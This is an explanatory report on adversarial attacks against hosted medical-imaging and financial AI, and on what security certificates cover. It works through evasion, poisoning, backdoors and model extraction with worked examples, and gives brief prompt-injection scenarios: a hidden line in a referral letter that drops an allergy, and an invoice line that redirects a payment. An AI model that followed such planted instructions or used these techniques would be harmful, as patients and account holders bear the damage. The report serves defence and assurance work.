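# Adversarial attacks and misclassification in cloud-hosted medical and financial AI: effects, costs and assurance

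## What is an adversarial attack, and how does it differ from an ordinary model error?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of an AI model's inputs, training data or instructions to make it give a wrong output. Hospitals use AI models to read scans and skin photographs, insurers to check claims, and banks to score loan applicants and detect fraudulent payments. Many of these institutions rent the models, or the machines that run them, from cloud providers.

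Adversarial attacks are older than the current generation of AI. By 2004 researchers had shown how to get junk mail past simple statistical filters. Interest grew after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute changes to an input that make a neural network err. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers this history and sorts the known attacks into a taxonomy. The current edition is from March 2025.

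### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most models that read scans or screen payments are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an X-ray or a card payment record, and scores how likely it is to belong to a class such as "cancer" or "fraud". The institution sets a decision threshold, and a score above it triggers an action, such as recalling the patient for tests or blocking the payment. A misclassification is a wrong output from a classifier, whether or not anyone caused it on purpose.

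Suppose a model screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, with these invented results:

| | Model flags | Model clears |
|---|---|---|
| Disease (100 people) | 90 | 10 false negatives |
| No disease (9,900 people) | 495 false positives | 9,405 |

A false negative is a missed case and a false positive is a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%. The same table works for payments, with fraud in place of disease.

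Overall accuracy in the example is just under 95%, but that figure is misleading on its own, since a model that cleared everybody would be 99% accurate and find no disease. A lower threshold would catch some of the ten missed patients but raise more false alarms. Where to set it depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which differ between medicine and finance.

### Errors that follow the data, and errors that someone looks for

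Ordinary errors stem from the data. The ten missed patients may have had small tumours, blurred images, or scans from a make of scanner that was rare in the training set. A fraud model trained on last year's payments will tend to miss a scam that began this spring. A few thousand test cases are enough to estimate the rate of such errors, as long as future cases resemble the test cases.

An attacker isn't bound by the rate at which errors occur by chance. They search for an input that makes the model err in their favour, and may be able to use the same method again. The chance error rate has little bearing on whether such an input exists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing that failure, whereas a deliberate search can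 find it directly.

A model that is accurate on ordinary inputs can fail on every adversarial one. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes three classifiers trained to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% respectively. After the researchers used full access to the models to make barely visible changes to the test images, all three scored 0%, with an average confidence of 100% in their wrong answers. These were research models, not hospital products, but the team had built them in the same way as well-known published systems, and their scores on ordinary images gave no indication of this weakness.

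Official guidance has begun to separate adversarial attacks from ordinary model errors. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part of its revised incident guidance for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible second part for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a single missed tumour or wrongly approved payment may look the same whether an attack or an ordinary error caused it.

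### The main kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system useless (an attack on availability), get a particular wrong output (integrity), or extract private data or details of the model (privacy). For models that generate text or images, they add a fourth goal, which is to bypass the owner's restrictions on use. Wrong diagnoses and missed frauds are mostly failures of integrity.

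An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output. Finlayson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a dermatologist adds faint noise to a photograph so that an insurer's model confirms the need for surgery. A fraudster might likewise adjust a few fields of a payment until the bank's detector scores it as legitimate. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of financial AI by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), includes both fraud records and company accounts among the targets.

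Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters training data so that the resulting model errs in general or on chosen cases. A hospital insider might relabel some malignant images as benign before the next round of training, and a fraud ring might get its own payments recorded as honest ones in a bank's data. A backdoor is a type of poisoning that makes the model err only when an input carries a particular mark, called a trigger. Ordinary test sets lack the mark, so they don't reveal the backdoor. Poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some way to influence the training data. The documented cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and Google's Gmail spam filter, all involved systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent them. Many financial models also retrain continuously.

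Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots. The attacker places instructions in material the model reads, so that the model follows them instead of those from its user or operator. A sentence hidden in a referral letter could make a hospital's summarising tool leave out a drug allergy. A line in a supplier's invoice could make a payment agent (a language model that can move money) send the payment to a different account. The weakness is in the design, because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs input data as a command. The injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when a third party plants it in a document or web page, often with the user as the victim.

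Model extraction differs from the other attacks because it need not cause any wrong output. The attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or build a copy. Someone could do this to a hosted X-ray reader by submitting thousands of images, or to a lender's scoring model by submitting thousands of made-up applications. Attackers generally can't make an exact copy, but researchers have stolen usable versions of several models from online services. An attacker can then practice evasion attacks on the copy.

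### What the attacker knows

An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the model's internal parameters and black-box if not. In gray-box cases, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's general design but not its parameters. A black-box attacker can often still send inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of a cloud service can. Some services return a score and others only a final label, but an attacker can use either to search for inputs that the model will misclassify. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

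An attacker can also work with hardly any queries by building or obtaining a stand-in model, making a white-box attack on it, and trying the result on the real target. Researchers say that an attack transfers when it also works against the second model. When Finlayson and colleagues tried this with separately trained stand-ins, the targets' accuracy fell to 0.01% for eye disease, 15.1% for collapsed lung and 37.9% for melanoma. The transferred attacks were almost as strong as direct white-box attacks for eye disease but weaker for the other two tasks. The stand-ins shared the targets' architecture, which helped. A real attacker in medicine may well be able to match the architecture too, because most of the successful published image models start from the same few pretrained networks.

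A hospital or bank may not be able to protect a model by keeping its workings secret. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy, following a long-standing rule of cryptography that a defence should survive an opponent who knows how it works. A model that withstands white-box attacks will also withstand black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

### How the search works

Evasion has a standard mathematical form. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that is small when the output agrees with the correct answer and large when it does not. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to make the loss large. For an input x with correct answer y, the task is to find the change d that will

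maximise L(x + d, y), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every i.

Here L is the loss, dᵢ is the change to the i-th number in the input (the brightness of one pixel, say) and e is the most that any single number may change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats this as part of a larger problem, which is to choose the model's parameters so that the worst loss an attacker can reach is, on average, as small as possible. Robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct outputs under a stated kind and amount of manipulation. The amount is e, so a claim of robustness that leaves it out means little. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted. Studies count it differently, so a reported rate should also come with an explanation of how it was counted.

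Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step method for finding d. It uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each input number increases. The attacker moves every number by the full e in whichever direction raises the loss:

d = e × sign(gradient of L).

A toy case can be worked by hand. Let a model reduce a skin photograph to four measurements between 0 and 1 and compute the score

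s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄,

flagging melanoma when s is above zero. A photograph of a real melanoma measures (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7). Its score is 1.2 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.4 = 0.5, and the model flags it. Now let the attacker move each measurement by at most 0.1. To hide the melanoma, the attacker lowers the two measurements with positive weights and raises the two with negative weights, which gives (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8). The score becomes 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.3, and the model clears the patient. No measurement moved by more than 0.1, yet the score moved by 0.8, because all four changes pushed the same way.

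Random changes of the same size seldom do this. Of the sixteen ways to move four measurements up or down, only two take this score below zero. The contrast grows with the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, weights all of size 2 and a limit of 0.001, changes that all push the same way shift the score by 0.001 × 2 × 10,000 = 20, while random ones mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.2. This is why a model can classify a noisy image correctly and still fail on one with less noise, carefully chosen. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after the one-step attack, which could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range.

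A neural network's gradient changes as the input changes, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent instead repeats a small step, each time recomputing the gradient and bringing any number that has changed by more than e back within that limit. Finlayson and colleagues used twenty rounds. To test whether the method misses much worse inputs, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, though they acknowledge that rare, isolated exceptions could exist.

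Researchers understand how to attack neural networks better than they understand why the attacks work. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) are evidence against this being the full explanation. An ordinary input and its one-step adversarial version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network's output was less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Another possible explanation is that models rely on patterns that do not match human perception.

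The limit e is a proxy for the right answer staying the same, and it suits photographs better than payments. A fraudster needs the money to arrive, but the payment doesn't have to look almost identical to an earlier one. Altered company accounts still have to add up, which e does not ensure. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-change tests are a poor match for real threats but defend them as a minimum. A model that fails them will almost certainly fail under realistic attack, but passing them does not show that a model would withstand one.

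### Who attacks, and why

Attackers want errors in a particular direction. Fraudsters want a fraud detector to miss their fraud, or an identity check to match them to someone else. In the second half of 2020 the face recognition service ID.me, which several US state agencies used to verify benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

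Claimants and those who bill on their behalf usually want false positives, since a diagnosis leads to payment. Insurers have the opposite interest. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that adds noise to images of mild eye disease so that fewer patients qualify for surgery. They also imagine a drug company that alters trial scans to show shrinking tumours. Insiders at any of these organisations can attack most easily, because they can reach images or training data before anyone checks them. Extortionists don't need to cause a particular error, since a credible threat to make a model useless to everyone may be enough to back a demand for money.

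The medical cases in that list began as thought experiments. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, summarising a 2019 article in *Science* by several of the same researchers, noted that adversarial examples had yet to make much impact outside the laboratory. Real attacks studied since then have often used crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing gradients.

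## What does cloud hosting change, and what do a provider's certificates cover?

When a hospital or bank rents a model, another company stores the model and operates the computers that run it. Each request leaves the institution and passes through software from several suppliers before a score or text comes back. This changes who can interfere with the model, and the institution must rely on security work that it can't inspect for itself. Providers offer certificates as evidence of that work.

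### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital sends chest X-rays to a hosted model that checks them for collapsed lung, and a bank sends card payment data to a hosted fraud detector. Both requests take roughly the same route.

| Step | What happens | Who can read or alter the request |
|---|---|---|
| Device | A scanner makes an image, or a customer's phone submits a payment | The patient, customer or fraudster, staff, and malicious software on the device (in medical chat, this includes other software in the user's browser) |
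| Institution's own systems | An archive stores the image, or a database adds the account's history | Staff, IT contractors and intruders on the internal network |
| Application | Software resizes the image, computes the detector's inputs, or adds instructions and documents to a chat | The application's vendor and its suppliers; authors of any documents it retrieves can add text |
| Network | An encrypted connection carries the request to the provider | Outsiders see its size and timing; a security device that decrypts traffic can read and change it |
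| Provider's interface | The provider checks the customer's credentials, counts requests and may filter them | The provider's staff; a thief with stolen credentials can send new requests |
| Model server | The server loads the model and computes an answer | The provider, the suppliers of its software and, in rare cases, another customer on the same hardware |
| Return | The application applies the decision threshold and shows a result or blocks a payment | The provider, the application's vendor and the institution's staff |

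Encryption protects the request only in transit. If someone has already altered an X-ray in the hospital's archive, the provider receives the altered image over a secure connection, from a genuine customer and in the correct format. Hospital archives are often poorly guarded. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Such servers are an obvious place for an attacker to start, although being able to read an image doesn't mean being able to replace it.

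For language models in hospitals, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, propose checks at four points on this route. The first checks who the user is and how often they send requests. The second screens the input for known attack patterns. After the model has answered, the third blocks any action outside the model's permitted scope, and the fourth requires a clinician or administrator to approve serious actions such as changing a patient's record. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiment to support it. Screening for known patterns would also do little against a faintly altered X-ray, which contains no suspicious text.

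### Practising on a public interface

Anyone with an account can query a hosted model, and the number of queries a black-box attack needs falls within ordinary use at a typical cloud service. How much this helps an attacker depends on the product. A lender's application form may return one decision per applicant after a delay, which makes testing attacks slow. But if the lender's software vendor has built on a general-purpose model that the provider also sells to the public, an attacker can open a separate account and test attacks there without contacting the lender. The vendor's system will have its own instructions, data processing and threshold, so some attacks that work on the public model will fail on the lender's system.

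Repeated queries can also yield a copy of the model. For simple models the method is school algebra. Many credit scores come from logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability p. Reversing the conversion gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The attacker chooses the inputs x and sees p, so each answer gives one linear equation in the n weights and the constant b. The attacker can solve for all of these values with n + 1 well-chosen queries. Recovering a score with 20 inputs takes 21 made-up applications. The four-measurement melanoma score in the previous section would take five queries. An input of all zeros gives the constant, and setting one measurement at a time to 1 gives the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2. If the service rounds its scores or returns only "approve" or "decline", each answer gives less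 information and the attacker needs more queries.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used extraction attacks to copy models hosted on two commercial services. They copied a decision tree on BigML, trained on German credit records, with 1,150 queries, and an income classifier on Amazon's machine learning service with 1,485. The copies were equivalent to the originals.

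Large language models have far too many parameters for this approach, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes extracting the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in queries. A model can't be run from its final layer alone, so it is more useful to copy its behaviour by collecting its answers and training a new model on them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had done this to its Claude models, with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Few fraudsters could work on that scale, but they would need to copy the model's behaviour on only one narrow task. Goh and colleagues warn that outsiders may be able to partly reconstruct a healthcare organisation's own model in the same way if they can reach it through an interface.

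### Shared starting points and tampered files

An attacker who uses a stand-in model may not need to query the target. Developers of medical image models commonly start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and the attacker can start from the same network. Bortsova and colleagues measured how well such attacks transfer in detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, abnormalities in chest X-rays, and breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. They tuned the changes to the images to transfer as well as possible while remaining hard to see.

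Attacks could transfer much better when the target and the stand-in network had both been pre-trained on ImageNet, even if their designs differed. The more pre-training had improved a model's performance, the better the attacks transferred. They transferred considerably less well when the two networks had learned from different data, and less well still when their designs also differed. A provider that fine-tunes a public network on a public dataset is therefore selling a model that outsiders can closely approximate. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers avoid relying only on standard components and avoid disclosing design details. The second recommendation is harder to accept because secrecy makes attacks harder but also deprives hospitals of information they need to judge the product.

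Attackers can also compromise an application through its supply chain. Vendors often build on free models from public repositories such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can upload an edited one. According to Goh and colleagues, an attacker can plant false medical information in a model's parameters while leaving its benchmark scores unchanged. They also cite research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived the main methods of safety training, so a hospital can't assume that further training will make a tampered model safe.

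The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry non-profit that publishes security controls for cloud and AI services. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend that a provider scan model files after training, sign them cryptographically and verify the signature whenever a model changes hands. The provider should also compare the files' checksums at least once a year. A checksum is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. A matching checksum proves that the file hasn't changed since the code was recorded, but a file that was already compromised at that point would still match.

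### Neighbours on the same hardware

Cloud providers sometimes run several customers' work on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that one program on a shared GPU can damage another program's model. The attacking program reads certain rows of memory very rapidly, which can disturb neighbouring cells and flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. On an NVIDIA A6000 card with GDDR6 memory, a single flipped bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%.

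One bit can matter so much because some bits set a number's scale. In the 16-bit format common in AI models, five bits hold the exponent, and flipping the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and outweighs everything else in the calculation.

The researchers attacked their own machine, not a cloud service. Error-correcting memory, which the A6000 supports, blocks these single-bit flips but can slow the model by up to 10%. The attacker also has to be running on the same GPU as the victim, and many providers don't share GPUs between customers in this way. A hospital's risk therefore depends on whether its provider does, and whether error correction is on.

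### Updates that the customer doesn't see

A provider can replace a model without changing the interface, so the customer's software keeps working, but the customer's test results are for the old version. Suppose a hospital recalls patients who score above 0.80, and an update lowers every score by 0.05. The model still ranks patients in the same order, but patients who previously scored between 0.80 and 0.85 are no longer recalled. An update can also reintroduce a weakness that the previous version did not have. Both problems can arise without an attacker.

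The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that providers number their versions, keep a dated log of changes and describe the effect of each change. Some services let customers stay on a fixed version for a time. A hospital that stays on a fixed version keeps its test results valid but waits longer for security fixes.

### What hosting makes harder

Cloud hosting makes attacks harder mainly by keeping the model's parameters on the provider's machines, which rules out direct white-box attacks. Attackers can still develop attacks on a substitute model and use them against the hosted one, but these did less damage in two of the three tasks that Finlayson and colleagues tested. A hospital that installs the model on its own servers loses some of this protection, because an insider or intruder could copy the model file.

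Providers can also fix a weakness for all their customers at once, without waiting for hospitals, which are often slow to update their own software.

Providers also see traffic from all their customers. A provider that sees the same pattern of unusual payments at forty banks can recognise a campaign that a single bank, seeing only ten such payments, may miss. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to confirm that a provider logs inputs by sender, time and model version, and uses the logs to detect adversarial inputs. Logging works best against attackers who need many queries. An attacker who has perfected an altered image on a substitute model submits it only once, and that request looks ordinary in the log. Because medical and payment records are sensitive, a provider may also have promised its customers not to keep them.

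### When every customer has the same flaw

If many institutions rent the same model, an attack that works on one institution may work on all of them. Such correlated failures can make the worst case far worse, even if the average harm stays the same.

Suppose a new attack method has a 10% chance of working on any given model. If 50 hospitals each have their own model and the models fail independently, the method works on five hospitals on average, and on more than twelve only about once in a thousand times. If all 50 rent the same model, the average is still five, but there is a 10% chance that the method works on every hospital. Five hospitals with a faulty X-ray reader could send their scans elsewhere for a few days, but if all 50 had the fault, the hospitals they would normally turn to might have it too. In finance, a fraudster who has found one payment that gets past a shared detector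 can try the same payment at each bank that uses the detector.

Real cases fall between these extremes. Hospitals set different thresholds and use different scanners, and some vendors fine-tune the shared model on their own data. The results of Bortsova and colleagues suggest that such fine-tuning would weaken a transferred attack. When hospitals share a model, one hospital's report can lead to a fix for all of them, but a faulty fix can also affect them all. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, with no attacker involved, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate, including many in hospitals and banks.

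### Who is responsible for what

Cloud providers have long shared security duties with their customers. The provider secures the buildings, machines and basic software, and the customer secures its own accounts, settings and data. AI adds at least one more party, because different companies may train the model, host it and sell the application.

HITRUST, a US certification body that began in healthcare, divides an AI system into three layers. The platform layer contains the model and the infrastructure that serves it. The application layer takes the user's input, passes it to the model and displays the answer. The usage layer is where staff work with the result. HITRUST's AI certification covers the first two layers, but not how a radiologist or fraud analyst responds to a wrong answer.

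Whoever trained the model is mostly responsible for protecting it against evasion. The Cloud Security Alliance assigns hardening a model against attack to the model provider alone, because it requires access to the parameters. The hospital or bank still controls who can submit inputs, where the threshold is set and what happens after an alert. Goh and colleagues add that the hospital or bank should test the model on cases like its own, such as the mix of patients its emergency department sees. Banks also remain answerable to their supervisors for models they buy.

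This division of responsibility can leave the assembled system untested. The model provider tests the model, the vendor tests the application and the hospital checks accuracy on its own patients. All three can do this properly without anyone testing whether an altered image from the hospital's archive would change the final recommendation. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to allocate responsibilities among its partners, suppliers and customers, but leaves the parties to decide who is responsible for what.

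### What the certificates examine

Five schemes come up often in contracts for hosted AI. None of them has the auditor attack the customer's model with manipulated inputs, and none sets a minimum level of robustness for the model. HITRUST and the Cloud Security Alliance come closest, because they expect the provider to run such tests and an assessor to look at the records.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls. The criteria, published by the American accountancy body AICPA in AICPA & CIMA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to AICPA & CIMA's *Mapping* (2023), the accountant judges whether the controls give reasonable assurance of meeting objectives set by the company's own management. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), for example, the accountant assesses the design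 of security controls for the AI evaluation group's testing platform on one day, August 1, 2025, against METR's own service commitments. A provider could include resistance to adversarial attack among its commitments, and the accountant would then have to consider it. Otherwise, a clean SOC 2 report is evidence about matters such as who can log in to the servers.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the general standard for managing information security. An auditor checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls for them and keeps both under review. These checks are relevant to stolen credentials and tampered files, two of the risks along the request's route. The standard has no requirements specific to AI models.

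ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI, and hospitals and banks that only use AI can be certified as well as providers. *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which reproduces the international text unchanged, requires the organisation to "define and document verification and validation measures" for its AI system and specify criteria for their use. The organisation chooses the tests and may set its own acceptable error rates. The guidance gives data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion (reconstructing private training data from a model's answers) as examples of AI-specific threats. It doesn't list evasion, although it says the list is incomplete and refers readers to a separate technical report on the robustness of neural networks. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate without having tested its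 model on a single adversarial image. ISO/IEC (2025) has since published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certification bodies that covers the competence and consistency of their auditors.

HITRUST's AI certification is more specific. It has up to 44 requirements and addresses 13 threats, including evasion and model extraction. It always accompanies a broader HITRUST security assessment. HITRUST certifies only deployed AI systems, and only for the organisations that provide them. These include a lender with a scoring system built into its loan software, but not a company whose staff paste documents into someone else's chatbot.

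Two of HITRUST's requirements deal directly with manipulated inputs. Under the first, the organisation must carry out "security assessments (e.g., AI red teaming, penetration testing)" before it deploys a new model and at least once a year. In red teaming, people play the part of attackers. The assessor examines a sample of the resulting reports, but the requirement sets no minimum number of attempts and no maximum success rate for the attacks. Under the second, the organisation must evaluate at least every six months whether it needs extra measures, such as training on adversarial examples, to make its models more resistant to evasion and poisoning. It must carry out any measures it judges necessary, but a company can meet this requirement as worded by documenting a decision to do nothing. The requirement applies only to non-generative models, so it does not cover medical chatbots.

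A vendor can use its AI provider's evidence to meet 4 of the 44 requirements in full and 21 in part, if the provider has had its own systems assessed and takes part in HITRUST's inheritance programme. The training measures against evasion are among the 4. This makes sense when the vendor uses the provider's model unchanged, but if the vendor has fine-tuned the model, the provider's evidence describes different parameters from those the vendor is using.

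The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, STAR for AI, is the most explicit about attacks. Its controls call for an analysis of the threats to each model, and its guidelines recommend both white-box and black-box tests. An auditor following the guidelines must verify that the provider simulates the most serious attacks, and must review the provider's documents to confirm that the defences work. The auditor should also check that the provider shares its findings with companies further down the supply chain, so a hospital's vendor could ask for them.

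How much of this has happened depends on the badge's level. Level 1 is a self-assessment with no outside audit, even with the optional automated check of the answers, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. Level 2 has become more demanding since its launch on November 20, 2025. At first, its main components were an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a completed questionnaire about the controls, according to the Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. Microsoft announced that it had earned Level 2 on the day of the launch. The Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification*, published in March 2026, now require certification bodies to assess organisations against the AI controls as part of an ISO audit. Two providers with a Level 2 badge may therefore have been examined quite differently.

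Certificates also last longer than many models. A HITRUST certificate is valid for one or two years, depending on the type of assessment, and a provider may replace its model several times in that period. The provider is supposed to test each replacement before releasing it, but the assessor may not see the test reports until the next assessment. A hospital or bank that wants to know about the model it is using today would have to ask for the test report and check which version the testers attacked, what methods they used and how often they succeeded.

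## How far can manipulated images and records change a diagnostic model's answer?

Most evidence about attacks on diagnostic models comes from laboratory tests on images. Researchers with full access to a model can usually drive its accuracy to zero. Without full access, their attacks have ranged from completely effective to almost harmless, depending largely on how closely the model they used to develop the attack resembled the target. Models that use patient records have been studied less.

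### The first medical attacks and the billing argument

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no earlier in-depth discussion of adversarial attacks on medical systems. They reduced the accuracy of three image classifiers to zero with near-invisible noise, and also tested adversarial patches. A patch is a visible blotch that an attacker computes once and can then place anywhere in any image, while this kind of noise must be recalculated for each image. As a control, the researchers pasted in patches made from real images, choosing those that the model had most confidently assigned to the targeted wrong class.

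| Model accuracy | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

Covering part of the image reduced the model's accuracy somewhat, but the computed patches reduced it far more. For melanoma, a transferred patch also reduced accuracy much more than transferred noise, which had left the model 37.9% accurate. The patch is visible to anyone who looks at the image, which is a drawback for an attacker.

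The argument that someone would want to manipulate a diagnostic model rests on how US medical care is billed. Insurers pay according to codes for each diagnosis and procedure, and some doctors "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than they provided. The preprint cites a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, and an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. If insurers start requiring a model's confirmation before they pay, people who already manipulate claims will have a reason to manipulate the model.

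A year later, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) moved the emphasis from images to insurance claims, because insurers were already using machine learning to process billing codes. In one example, the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, since insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It told them to bill for the component conditions, such as high blood pressure, instead. Every code submitted is true, but the choice of codes changes the insurer's answer. This is good evidence that people shape records to get past automated checks, but much weaker evidence that anyone would add computed noise to a scan.

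### What decides whether an attack transfers

An outsider would normally have to develop an attack on a stand-in model. Bortsova and colleagues measured how much of the attack's strength remains when it is used on the real target. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every diseased case ranks below every healthy one. In the results below, the target and the stand-in were trained on the same medical images, and "pre-trained" means both were first trained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet.

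| AUC of the target model | Eye disease | Chest X-rays | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained, stand-in of the same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained, stand-in of a different design | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Not pre-trained, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Not pre-trained, stand-in of the same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Not pre-trained, stand-in of a different design | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

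The lymph-node models were a partial exception to this pattern. Pre-training did not make them more accurate, and attacks transferred less well between pre-trained models than between models trained from scratch. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that the more pre-trained networks keep using what they learned from ImageNet, the more they resemble one another. That would explain why pre-training made the biggest difference to attacks on the eye-disease models, whose accuracy it had also improved the most.

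Attacks were also weaker when the stand-in model was trained on different images from the target. For eye-disease models without pre-training, the AUC under attack was 0.44 when the stand-in was trained on the same images, 0.56 when it was trained on a different set of equal size, and 0.75 when that different set was half as large. Training on private images therefore gives a vendor some protection, probably more than in this experiment, because both sets came from one public collection.

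Attacks had even less effect on models trained on few images without pre-training. With a tenth of the data, the eye-disease model's AUC fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but a model that poor is of little use to a clinic. Pre-training raised its AUC to 0.88, and the attack then cut it to 0.13.

The attacker also has to keep the change hard to see. Bortsova and colleagues settled on a limit of 1% of the brightness range, though changes of that size were already faintly visible on chest X-rays. At that limit, the same noise did almost no harm when they shuffled it at random across the image. Larger changes generally did more damage but were easier to notice, and the researchers concluded that medical models may not be very easy to attack without inside access.

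### Falsifying the disease itself

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested falsification that changes what the picture shows, unlike faint noise, which leaves a tumour visible to a human reader. Using mammograms from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, they trained one image generator to insert cancerous-looking tissue into healthy images and another to remove cancerous tissue from images of real cancers. Both were generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and a second is trained to tell them from real images, so the fakes become steadily more convincing.

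The researchers then tested the fakes on a cancer detector they had built. It had correctly classified 44 of 74 real cancer images and 319 of 364 real negative ones. Given the fake versions, it classified 42 of those 44 cancer images as negative and 209 of the 319 negative ones as cancer. The fakes reversed 251 of 363 correct answers, or 69.1%.

It is debatable whether the model made a mistake, because a model that reports no tumour after someone has erased it has read the image correctly. The detector's AUC scores are consistent with this view. It scored 0.82 on real images and 0.94 on fakes, with the fakes judged against what the generators had tried to depict. Training a model to ignore faint noise would not help much against this attack, because the attack changes what the image shows.

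Five breast radiologists also looked at 436 images, half of them fake, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They then studied 100 real images side by side with their falsified versions and marked 440 new images in the same way.

| Reader's experience | Fakes spotted, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
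| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

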